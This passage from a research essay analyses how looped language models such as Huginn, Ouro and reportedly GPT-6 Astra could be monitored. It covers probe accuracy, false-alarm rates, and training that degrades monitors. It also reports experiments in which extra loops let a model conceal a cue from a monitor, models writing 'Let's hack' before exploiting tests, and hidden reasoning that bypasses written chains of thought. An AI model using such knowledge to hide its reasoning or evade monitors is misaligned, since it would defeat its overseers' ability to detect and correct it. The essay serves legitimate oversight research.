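A classifier can get a high AUC by recognising which questions Huginn usually gets wrong, without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. This is especially easy on SVAMP. Du and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of its 1,000 test questions. All 20 were wrong for 454 questions and right for 486, so only 60 questions had both right and wrong answers. A classifier that judged only the question could therefore do almost as well as theirs.

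Their other experiment largely rules this out as the whole explanation. They used the classifier's score $r$ to choose one of the 20 answers, drawing answers at random and accepting each with probability

$$\exp\big((r - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the 20 and $\beta$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. All 20 answers belong to the same question, so recognising hard questions doesn't help. Accuracy on SVAMP rose from 51.7% to 53.8%. This looks like a small gain, but selection can only help on the 60 mixed questions. Subtracting the 486 questions that Huginn always gets right leaves about 31 correct answers without selection and 52 with it. The classifier thus picked a right answer for about 87% of the mixed questions, compared with 52% for a single run.

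On GSM8K, selection raised accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%, while a majority vote among the 20 answers reached only 33.3%. Du and colleagues also tested transfer between tasks by selecting answers with a classifier trained on a different dataset. A classifier trained on commonsense questions still improved Huginn's accuracy on mathematics, but they don't report its AUC on the new task, so we don't know how many errors it would catch.

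They also trained classifiers on only the first few iterations and found that performance rose with each added iteration, then levelled off. This doesn't show that a monitor could stop a faulty run early, because the states come from the positions of the finished answer. Each position takes in the answer token before it, so even at iteration 1 the classifier has access to words that Huginn generated after 32 iterations. Comparing it with a classifier that received the same words but no later hidden states would show how much the iterations add.

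### What differs between right and wrong runs

Du and colleagues also looked for an interpretable difference between correct and incorrect runs. The states of correct runs had higher entropy and lower effective rank, which they take to mean more information and less noise. But both quantities measure how evenly the singular values of the same matrix of token states are spread, so they usually rise and fall together. The entropy uses the squared values and the effective rank uses the unsquared ones, so the opposite movements may reflect something about the smaller singular values, but they are weak support for a distinction between information and noise. Both measures also depend on the number of tokens, so a difference in length between right and wrong answers could contribute to the result.

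Their decoded examples are easier to interpret. They applied Huginn's coda at four points in runs on sums with one-digit results. For (3 × 2) + 1, the leading digit was 6 at the second and third points and 7 at the last. For (8 − 2) + 2, it was 6 at the last three points, and the correct 8 ranked no higher than third. The digit 6 appears in neither question but is the intermediate result of both, so Huginn seems to have finished the first step of (8 − 2) + 2 and got stuck before the second. These are six chosen examples, but they are better evidence of step-by-step work than the averages of Lu and colleagues, in which the final result was ahead of the intermediate one. A monitor would have to know the intermediate result to recognise this kind of failure.

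### What probes detect and what the model reports

One could also ask the model whether an answer is right. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, compared this with probes on four versions of Ouro, running each with one to eight loops. One task was to say whether a question and its answer were safe, with examples from BeaverTails, a public labelled dataset. The other was to judge solutions to hard mathematics problems. They trained linear probes on 16,000 examples per task, using states from 80% of the way through the layers.

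With more loops, the model's own verdicts generally became more accurate and the probes slowly became less accurate, so the gap between them narrowed. Chen and colleagues suggest that looping partly degrades the information in the states. They plot the results without giving the numbers, and call the study preliminary.

A linear probe's score can fall without any loss of information, since the state may still contain the information in a form the probe can't use. Ouro also wasn't trained to run loops 5 to 8, and its states drift there, so a decline in those loops is weak evidence about normal use. The texts came from other sources, such as a large Qwen model that wrote the mathematics solutions. The experiment therefore measures how well faults can be detected from Ouro's states when it reads text it didn't write, and a monitor of Ouro's own reasoning might do better or worse.

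In a second experiment, they added a concept to the state at one loop and asked Ouro whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Ouro named the concept more accurately only when they injected it in the final loop. Earlier injections may have faded before the model could report them, as many of Wang and Reid's edits did. Whatever the cause, asking Ouro about its early loops can't replace recording them.

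### Wrong answers, harmful requests and deception

A classifier for wrong answers doesn't detect deception. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer gets the same label as one that makes a mistake, and a model that solves the task correctly while pursuing a hidden aim gets the label "correct". Du and colleagues say that their labels don't cover safety. A deception probe would need runs in which researchers know the model intended to mislead. A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no such probe on a looped model.

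The nearest published test detects harmful requests. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, trained a linear probe on Ouro's state after each loop and tested it by cross-validation on 300 prompts. Here AUC is the chance that a harmful prompt scores above a harmless one:

| Model | AUC after one loop | AUC after four loops |
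|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.960 | 0.982 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.967 | 0.986 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.982 | 0.989 |

These probes improved slightly with depth, while those of Chen and colleagues got worse. The studies used different texts and layers, and only Chen and colleagues ran more than four loops, so the decline may come mostly from loops beyond the number used in training.

A monitor could use this information to act before the model has written anything. But the probe detects a property of the user's text, and it may rely largely on vocabulary. Some of the harmful prompts had harmless counterparts on the same topic, but those from one of the three sources did not. A classifier that reads only the prompt would be a useful comparison. The method also works on models without loops. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on the final layer of one such model, Llama-3.1-8B,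 had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 99% on one benchmark and 83% on BeaverTails. Ouro's high score may therefore not hold on other prompts.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose that a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and that the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless requests trigger an alarm. That makes 999 false alarms. The number of harmful requests caught depends on how the scores are distributed, which the AUC alone doesn't determine. If harmful and harmless requests both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, the share caught is

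$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) - 2.33\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking this gives:

| What the monitor reads | AUC | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-loop state, with a probe fitted there | 0.986 | 78 | 999 | 7% |
| One-loop state, with a probe fitted there | 0.967 | 61 | 999 | 6% |
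| One-loop state, with a direction from four loops | 0.887 | 27 | 999 | 3% |

Even with the best probe, about 13 of every 14 alarms are false. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would cut the number of false alarms to 100, but the monitor would then catch only 51 of the 100 harmful requests. Under these assumptions, even the small fall in AUC from 0.986 to 0.967 raises the number of missed harmful requests from 22 to 39.

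The base rate matters just as much when the monitor flags wrong answers. Huginn gets two thirds of GSM8K wrong, so even a mediocre classifier's alarms would mostly be correct on that test. The same classifier would produce mostly false alarms on a model that rarely makes mistakes.

### A probe fitted at one loop count can fail at another

For the last row of the table, Azizi and colleagues computed the direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones at full depth, then used it to score the states after one loop. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUC was 0.887, compared with 0.967 for a probe fitted at that loop, and the refusal directions computed at the two depths had a cosine similarity of only 0.486. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the cosine similarity was 0.842, and the AUC fell only from 0.982 to 0.966.

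The test changes the method as well as the loop count, since the direction comes from a difference between average states and the probe from a fitted classifier. Separating the two effects would also require the direction's AUC on the full-depth states. Still, the low cosine in the smaller model is a good reason to test a probe before reusing it at a different loop count.

A stable AUC isn't enough either, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the example above, suppose running fewer loops raised every score by one standard deviation. The order and the AUC would stay the same, but at the old threshold, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 9,200. If every score fell by the same amount, the monitor would catch 41 harmful requests instead of 78.

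An operator could cause this by reducing the loop count to save money, without changing the weights. The timing would also be bad, because Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro refuses harmful requests less often at low loop counts. An operator who lets the loop count vary needs a separate probe and threshold for each setting, or at least a test on labelled prompts at each.

### Tokens whose prediction changes between loops

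Simpler signals need no labels. For example, an observer can decode the state after every loop and flag the tokens whose top prediction changes, which would leave less text to review if most tokens never change. In an informal forum report, one user of Ouro-2.6B found that over 95% of tokens were the same at every loop, and that many of the changes affected only phrasing.

Published figures come close to this on mathematics, but not everywhere. In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Ouro write answers with four loops, then checked what it would have predicted at each position with only one. Each loop of Ouro attends only to states from the same loop, so this is equivalent to reading the prediction at loop 1 of the full run. In the table, Olszowiec and colleagues count a token as unchanged if its top prediction stays the same from the first iteration to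 the last.

| Study | Model | Text | Unchanged since the first loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Ouro-2.6B | GSM8K | 94.9% |
| Jin and colleagues | Ouro-1.4B | GSM8K | 93.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | Ouro-2.6B, fine-tuned | GSM8K | 89.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | Ouro-2.6B, fine-tuned | IFEval (following instructions) | 75.7% |
| Olszowiec and colleagues | Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo | Answers on four sets of prompts | 76–89% |
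| Olszowiec and colleagues | Huginn | Answers on four sets of prompts | 33% |

Jin and colleagues' figures compare only the first loop with the last, so the share of tokens that agree at all four loops can't exceed those figures. The forum figure is plausible for predictable text, but an observer would have to review about a quarter of all tokens from the fine-tuned model on IFEval, and most tokens from Huginn.

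It's also unclear how well the flags identify errors. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the number of prediction changes per token varied by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. Huginn changed its prediction more often on sums with larger numbers, 1.7 times per token for three-digit sums and 1.3 for one-digit sums. Neither result shows whether wrong answers contain more changes than right ones, which is the difference a monitor would rely on.

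*LoopCD* (2026) reports that numbers, arithmetic operators, punctuation and words that mark a reasoning step are among the most frequent types of "hard" token in Huginn's answers to 600 GSM8K questions. These tokens are common in any written solution to a math problem, so their frequency doesn't show that they are over-represented among hard tokens, which would be encouraging.

Reading every loop adds little computation on Ouro. According to *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026), Ouro's released code already runs all the loops for every token. The extra work is one multiplication by the output matrix per loop, about 100 million operations. Reading three extra loops adds roughly 3% to the computation needed to run Ouro-2.6B. On Huginn, the monitor would have to run the two-layer coda after every pass of the four-layer block, which increases the computation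 per iteration by more than half.

### Entropy and exit timing

The entropy of the next-token probabilities is another signal that takes little compute, and it partly overlaps with changes in the prediction between loops. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B so that a new token could skip the first two loops, which changed 1.6% of its predictions on GSM8K. By their figures, about two thirds of the changes fell on the 6% of tokens where the full model gave its first choice a probability below one half. If changes between ordinary loops follow the same pattern, counting them adds only a little information beyond the final entropy.

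Confidence can also become less reliable from loop to loop. Olszowiec and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy when predicting the text of prompts. In the two reasoning versions of Ouro, the gap grew from 0.13–0.14 at the first loop to 0.18–0.21 at the sixth. The models ran for two more loops than in training, which may account for some of the increase. A monitor that relies on low entropy at the last loop could therefore approve wrong answers.

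Of the signals tested so far, exit timing has performed worst. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's exit gate signals a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the leading token stops changing. Popescu (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, found that simple confidence measures often match or outperform learned gates at deciding when to stop. The gate is also close to useless for safety, because it stops at nearly the same loop on harmful and harmless prompts. At the setting that stopped Ouro-1.4B-Thinking earliest, Azizi and colleagues measured an average exit at loop 2.44 on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones, and the difference did not exceed 0.06 loops in any model or setting.

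### Training can change what a probe measures

Developers may also train on the same signals that a monitor reads. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a looped model writes an answer $y$, and training makes its tokens more likely if the answer earns a high reward. The update uses only the probabilities $P^{(T)}$ from the last loop. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, replace the log-probability of each token $y_j$ with a weighted sum over all loops:

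$$\log P^{(T)}(y_j) \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t \log P^{(t)}(y_j), \qquad \sum_t \omega_t = 1$$

This method trains each loop directly towards the tokens of rewarded answers. It raised the score of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on the MATH-500 benchmark from 75.6% to 86.0%, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary method, so developers have good reason to adopt it.

Williams and Tureci report that output entropy fell further than under the ordinary method, but they didn't test any monitor. Their method probably also makes the loops agree more often, so an observer would see fewer changes between loops. The model may now reach its conclusions sooner, or the early loops may have learned to predict the usual token while later loops still settle the difficult cases. Counting the changes can't show which. *LoopRPT* (2026) trains mainly on the tokens where a teacher model has the highest entropy,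 the ones an entropy monitor would flag.

Other training signals depend even more directly on what a monitor would read. Williams and Tureci describe earlier work by Ren (2025), who decoded each of Huginn's intermediate states into text, had another language model grade it, and used the grades as rewards. Accuracy on GSM8K improved by 4.27%. But this trains the model to produce states whose decoded text looks good to a grader, which would make that text less reliable for a monitor. Du and colleagues propose using their classifier's score as a reward in future work, which would create the same problem for the classifier.

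Using a classifier to select answers weakens it as a monitor, even if the weights never change. When Huginn generates 20 answers and the classifier picks one, the wrong answers that get through are mostly ones it scored highly, so running the same classifier again would miss them. Du and colleagues recognise part of this risk and set $\beta$ above zero so that selection doesn't always take the top-scoring answer and exploit the classifier's mistakes. A second classifier could help if it made different mistakes, for example because it reads other layers.

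Probes that rely on a side effect of errors are especially fragile, because training can remove the side effect without removing the errors. To check for this, a developer would need labelled runs from the newly trained model, since the probe will still work on recordings from the old one.

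## How much oversight is lost when reasoning moves from text into iterations?

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Someone who reads a model's written reasoning can also notice things that nobody thought to label, if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Looped models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. How much oversight is lost depends on how much written reasoning they omit and on what kind of model the developer would otherwise have built.

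### Why hard problems leave a written trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information in a chain of thought. The first is necessity, since a model doing a calculation too long for a single pass has to store intermediate results as text and read them back in. The model learned to use words from human writing, so by default people can understand what it stores. The second is habit, since models often write out reasoning they could have done silently.

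Training also makes the text easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only a reasoning model's final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests, and monitors can catch that statement more easily than the resulting code.

Korbak and colleagues describe several limits to monitoring a model's written reasoning. A hard task forces some reasoning into the text, but the incriminating part may be short enough to stay in the hidden states, and some harmful actions need little reasoning at all. Heavy reinforcement learning may make the text drift away from readable English, and training the text to look good may make it a less accurate account of the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also list recurrent architectures such as Huginn's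 as a separate threat, because these weaken the argument that hard tasks force reasoning into the text. An overseer would then rely more on the model's habit of reasoning in text, which training can change.

### A necessary chain of thought can still leave things out

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks the model could solve without writing out its reasoning. On such tasks, the text can be a justification for an answer the model already has. They expected monitoring to work when the model needs the text to solve the task.

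Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found failures in those cases too. They used difficult classification tasks, such as medical diagnosis, and selected cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a chain of thought. They then compared prompts with and without one attribute, such as the patient's sex. If the model reaches the target answer at rate $p_{11}$ with the attribute and $p_{01}$ without it, then under their assumptions the attribute influenced at least this share of the target answers:

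$$R = \frac{p_{11} - p_{01}}{p_{11}}$$

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, the attribute influenced at least 20% of the correct answers, and the chain of thought should mention that influence in at least 20% of them. On the medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the models almost never mentioned either.

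For instance, the model may need text to convert laboratory values, while the patient's sex changes its decision within a single pass. The text is then necessary for the answer but not for the part the overseer cares about. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when that part itself takes many consecutive passes, and they think the near-perfect results of Emmons and colleagues probably came from such tasks.

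If they are right, looping would weaken oversight even for models that still write long chains of thought. A model can do more reasoning in each pass, so fewer of its plans or biases would take so many passes that they had to appear in the text.

### What a log of the iterations leaves out

An operator could try to make up for the missing text by decoding the state after every iteration and logging the most likely tokens. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) assesses written reasoning by its legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and its coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These criteria are also useful for judging the log. Each entry is a legible word, but the log covers little of the reasoning because it only records successive guesses about the same next word.

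In the starfish question, the log would show "fish" changing to "echinoderm". A written solution could add that starfish have a water vascular system and no backbone, and a reader could check whether that supports the answer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out more generally that a readable intermediate state is a snapshot of a computation, not an explanation of it. Written reasoning often does explain, because the model learned from people who explained their reasoning.

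The log also has a different role in the computation from written reasoning. When a model reasons in text, the written token is the only thing that returns from the top of the network to the bottom. (Attention can also retrieve vectors from earlier positions, but with ordinary caching these enter no lower than the layer that produced them.) Ouro's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so a token can carry at most 15.6 bits. Between two loops, Ouro passes on 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. Most of that capacity may go unused, but a reader can't tell from the log what information was passed on.

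Changing a word in a chain of thought changes the model's later input, so it is easy to test whether the word matters. In a looped transformer, the equivalent test requires editing the hidden state, because changing a word in a log of the iterations has no effect on the model. Later loops may also undo the edit to the hidden state.

Text also takes less space to store than internal states and is easier to search. A thousand tokens take about 2 kilobytes at 16 bits each. For the same text, Ouro-2.6B's states at the ends of its four loops would take about 16 megabytes, and its states at all 192 virtual layers almost 800 megabytes. An investigator can search stored text for a password or a person's name, but searching stored states requires a probe for each question, and the probe has to match the model version that produced the states.

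The log is still worth having alongside the text, because a reviewer can use it to find words the model revised, and it takes little to produce on Ouro. But it works much better as a supplement to a chain of thought than as a replacement for one.

### Counting the steps between two tokens

Hidden serial depth limits how much a model can do before it has to write something. Ouro-2.6B has a hidden serial depth of 192 virtual layers. Huginn's is 68 at 16 iterations, 132 at 32 and 260 at 64.

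Suppose a calculation takes 1,000 layers in sequence. A model with 48 layers per pass would need at least 21 passes and would write at least 20 tokens between the first and the last. With 192 layers per pass, it would need at least 6 passes and 5 tokens. The actual numbers would usually be higher, because a model rarely uses every layer for the same calculation.

Layers are a crude measure of depth because they vary in what they do, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. Adding 2,048 numbers takes eleven. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of such operations between two interpretable points, measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody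 can find that circuit for a large model in practice, so published figures are upper bounds.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding which points count as interpretable. The model must have learned from human-understandable material to produce tokens there, and developers must not add other kinds of output or train the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a context of $S$ tokens, they estimate the depth as

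$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where the brackets round up. For a looped model, they multiply the depth of one loop by the number of loops. With a context of 4,096 tokens, this comes to 73 operations per virtual layer for Ouro-2.6B and 81 for Huginn. The last column below applies the formula to every virtual layer and leaves out small extras such as Huginn's adapter.

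| Model | Iterations | Virtual layers | Fewest tokens written during 1,000 sequential layers | Estimated operations in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 1 | 48 | 20 | 3,500 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 192 | 5 | 14,000 |
| Huginn-3.5B | 16 | 68 | 14 | 5,500 |
| Huginn-3.5B | 32 | 132 | 7 | 10,700 |
| Huginn-3.5B | 64 | 260 | 3 | 21,100 |

Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues find none above 17,000. By this rough estimate, an eight-layer model from 2025 exceeds that figure when run for 64 iterations.

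Absolute depth figures depend heavily on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, a small ordinary model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an upper bound of 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues allow each operation to do more and get about 1,900 for the same model's 26 layers. They suggest reporting a secret architecture's depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method to measure both.

Which points count as interpretable can matter even more. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that writes a block of text by revising it over up to 48 steps, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. If the intermediate states count as interpretable, the model's depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma model. If they don't, its depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

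The same argument doesn't reduce Ouro's depth from 192 layers to 48, even though its output head can decode every loop. The next loop receives the whole state rather than the decoded token, so a calculation can continue through the parts of the state that the readout misses. Sheffield and colleagues' rule therefore counts all four loops.

Their measure also doesn't depend on how readable the text is. It stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish, because they wanted a number that developers can calculate before training. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is useful.

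### A cache can connect one token's last loop to the next token's first

The depths above assume that each loop attends only to states from the same loop at earlier positions. Under this assumption, information from Ouro's fourth loop can reach the first loop of the next token only through the token the model writes.

Sharing a cache between loops removes this restriction. If an operator keeps only the keys and values from the fourth loop, as Zhu and colleagues did to save memory, the first loop at the next position reads vectors that the fourth loop produced. A calculation can then continue from token to token without passing through the text. In Ouro-2.6B, a layer in the fourth loop comes 144 virtual layers after the same layer in the first, so each further token can add 144 virtual layers to the longest path. Over a 500-token answer, that path grows from 192 virtual layers to about 72,000.

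Sheffield and colleagues warn that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens when looped models share a cache across depths. Ouro wasn't trained with a shared cache, so it probably hasn't learned to use one for long calculations, but a model trained with one could learn to. Sharing the cache hardly affected Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K, so a developer might adopt it just to save memory and not notice the effect on oversight.

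### What models can do without writing

A large hidden depth shows only that long silent calculations are possible. Lu and colleagues tested how much Huginn benefits from its iterations by asking it to answer GSM8K problems without showing any working. Strict scoring accepts only answers in the expected format, while flexible scoring also accepts other formats.

| Written reasoning | Iterations | Strict | Flexible |
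|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | 3.11% | 3.11% |
| No | 8 | 4.47% | 4.47% |
| No | 16 | 4.78% | 4.78% |
| No | 32 | 4.93% | 4.93% |
| No | 64 | 4.70% | 4.70% |
| No | 128 | 4.93% | 4.93% |
| No | 256 | 4.62% | 4.62% |
| Yes | 64 | 24.87% | 38.13% |

At 256 iterations, Huginn runs 1,028 virtual layers per token but scores no higher than at 16 iterations, which fits the finding that its states mostly settle early. Written reasoning raises its score five- to eightfold, so iterations don't replace text for this model.

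The comparison favours text in one respect, because a 100-token solution at 64 iterations takes the model through up to 26,000 virtual layers in sequence, far more than any silent run. But the flat scores from 32 to 256 iterations suggest that more depth wouldn't help Huginn much. Lu and colleagues also tested a small model that had learned mathematics from texts that usually show the working. Its failure to answer immediately is weak evidence about models trained to reason silently.

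A looped model with 3 billion parameters can match written reasoning if a newer training method teaches a set of hidden positions to predict the steps of a written solution in parallel. The output head can then recover many of those steps, because the training made them decodable. Training that rewarded only the final answer would not ensure that the steps could be recovered.

Research on ordinary models offers some evidence about silent planning, but none of it isolates the effect of depth. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that larger Qwen-3 models are better at planning for later words. When writing rhyming verse, the models track what the line has to rhyme with, but even the large ones don't choose the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. Larger models also have wider states and more knowledge, so looping more times through the same weights may not have the same effect.

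*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict later reasoning from hidden states early in a chain of thought, and generally found little foresight. The exceptions were tasks with a regular structure, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. In those tasks, the length of the reasoning follows from the length of the question, so a probe could predict the reasoning's length without detecting a plan. Where the probes failed, a plan may still have existed in a form they couldn't detect.

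A model that can carry out a silent strategy would not necessarily find one. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) studies whether models find such strategies by training them on planning tasks of a fixed depth and scoring only the final goal. This matters for looped models because their extra depth is dangerous only if training leads them to use it for something an overseer would want to read. Huginn's scores show that depth alone doesn't lead to such use.

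### The same depth without loops

A 60-layer block run twice can do about as much sequential work between tokens as an ordinary 120-layer model, so both must write out intermediate reasoning at about the same point. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses this argument to explain why looping need not be worse than adding layers. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, a 100-layer model has to write parts of it down, whether or not some of its layers share weights.

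The looped model may even be easier to oversee, because it has half as many distinct layers and, if trained like Ouro, gives a usable readout after each loop. Its shared weights also restrict which functions it can compute.

On the other hand, shared weights may make repeated procedures easier to learn. Sesodia and colleagues' looped model, for example, followed a chain of links more gradually than an ordinary model of equal depth. If looped models use their depth more efficiently for such procedures, the same number of layers could support longer unwritten reasoning. We don't know whether any such advantage extends from synthetic tasks to the planning that overseers worry about.

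Comparing models at equal depth is also artificial for the models studied here, because few developers would build an ordinary 192-layer model with only 2.6 billion parameters. Looping keeps the memory needed for that depth manageable, so it may lead developers to choose deeper models than they otherwise would.

### The same number of parameters

A developer with a fixed memory budget might instead compare Ouro-2.6B with an ordinary 2.6-billion-parameter model. The looped model has several times the hidden serial depth of the ordinary one, so the necessity argument is correspondingly weaker. It is also more capable, and greater capability from any source can reduce the need for written reasoning.

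In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether looped models are harder to monitor. They gave models questions with an added cue, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess. A second language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged using the cue. Their score is the rate of acknowledgement divided by the same fraction $R$ that Bürger and colleagues use, with a maximum of 1.

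Looped models did not score systematically lower than ordinary ones matched for parameters, layers or effective depth. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that looping by itself makes written reasoning much less useful. But the looped and ordinary models differ in training data, later training and writing style, and these differences could hide a moderate effect in either direction. The available looped models are also small.

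Wang and colleagues also changed the loop count while keeping the weights the same, which removes most of those confounders. They ran the two Ouro-Thinking models with four, six and eight loops on eight tasks. When they told Ouro-1.4B-Thinking not to mention the cue, its scores on three tasks fell as follows:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
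| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed relatively stable. The declines appeared when the model was prompted to hide the cue or evade a monitor, so they mainly show that extra loops can make deliberate concealment more successful on some tasks.

However, Ouro was trained with four loops, and its states drift when it runs more. If the extra loops made it worse at solving problems unaided, it would depend more on the cue, and the score could fall without any change in how it writes. Suppose it acknowledges the cue in 40% of its correct answers, with or without the extra loops. If it is right half the time without the cue and always with it, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 80%. If the extra loops reduce its unaided accuracy to 20%, $R$ rises to 0.8 and the score falls to 50%.

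Wang and colleagues report that accuracy stayed comparable on most tasks and that changes in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in the score ($\rho = -0.126$). This makes the explanation less likely, though accuracy on prompts that contain the answer is a weak measure of reasoning ability. A looped model trained over a wide range of loop counts would be a better test. Huginn was trained that way, but it rarely made meaningful use of the cues and didn't reliably follow the instructions.

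### A model that writes its reasoning

The loss of oversight would be greatest if a looped model that reasons without writing text replaced one that writes out its reasoning. An overseer would have to rely on readouts, probes and interventions that still miss much of what the model's states contain. Huginn's GSM8K scores suggest that, for models like it, this replacement would currently reduce accuracy too much.

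Looped models can also reason in text, as Ouro's Thinking versions do. In practice, the loss of oversight therefore depends on how much their text shrinks or loses content as the loop count rises. Running more loops per token uses computation that could have gone to writing more tokens. Astral Codex Ten argues that a developer with a fixed budget will look for the best balance between the two, which may well be a few loops and plenty of text. Better hardware or training methods could shift that balance.

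The number of tokens is only a rough guide to what an overseer has lost. A model might stop writing out routine arithmetic, or it might stop writing down its goals. The text could shrink by the same amount in both cases, but only the second would seriously weaken a monitor that looks for harmful intent. The cue experiments address part of this problem by testing for one specific influence on the answer.

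### The iteration count can change after training

Changing a single setting may let an operator run a looped model at a greater depth than its developer tested. Huginn's sampling formula implies that only about one training batch in twenty used 64 or more iterations. Anyone with the weights can run the model at 64, which gives it almost twice the hidden serial depth it has at 32, the training average.

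Developers have an economic reason to use this flexibility. They could do most of the training at a low loop count, which takes less computation, and raise the count later with little or no fine-tuning. An ordinary model of the same final depth would need more computation at every training step. A commitment to a shallow architecture is therefore easier to abandon if the architecture has loops.

Current models limit how far operators can usefully raise the number of iterations. Ouro gets worse at many tasks beyond four loops, and Huginn's arithmetic without written steps stops improving at about 32 iterations. Both limits depend on training and are not inherent to looped models. Methods that keep the loop stable make higher counts safer to run, and so more attractive to operators who want better answers.

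Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking the greatest depth a model uses in practice. They add that its typical range and the greatest depth at which it still performs well could also be informative. In a pre-release evaluation of a looped model, the last of these matters most because it shows how much deeper the same weights could go. The results on Ouro show that a monitoring test run at four loops can't establish how well monitoring works at eight.

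Training may also preserve some of the oversight that extra depth puts at risk. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that restores much of the monitoring value of degraded chains of thought and improves monitoring of models whose reasoning had not degraded. If the method also works on looped models, it could make them more likely to write down reasoning that affects their actions. A looped model could still do that reasoning in its iterations instead, so developers would have to check that it keeps writing the reasoning down when the loop count goes up.

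## What does GPT-6 Astra show about monitoring a looped frontier model?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, may be the first looped frontier model. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It hasn't published Astra's design, and in September it attributed the decline in monitorability to causes other than looping.

### Reports, confirmations and guesses

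On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told the site that the technique improves performance, but that Astra and models like it will reveal less of their thinking. According to the article, this isn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post from later that month, quotes the article's main passages.

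Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X about four hours later. He wrote that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't mention loops.

His colleagues were no clearer. Micah Carroll said it was false that OpenAI uses "neuralese", a term for reasoning in vectors instead of words. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a lab trains a frontier-scale "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model would be one of the darkest of the AI era, and that "this day is not today". Taken literally, his statement contradicts the report, but he may have meant a model that reasons mostly without text. Joshua Achiam would "neither confirm nor deny" any of it.

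Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, comes closest to reporting that OpenAI confirmed the looped design. He writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. Kahn is paraphrasing, however, and the posts by Pachocki, Carroll and Korbak don't go that far. The monitorability section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers only to "any architectural changes". The report of a looped design is therefore credible, but OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed it, and none of these statements gives a number of iterations.

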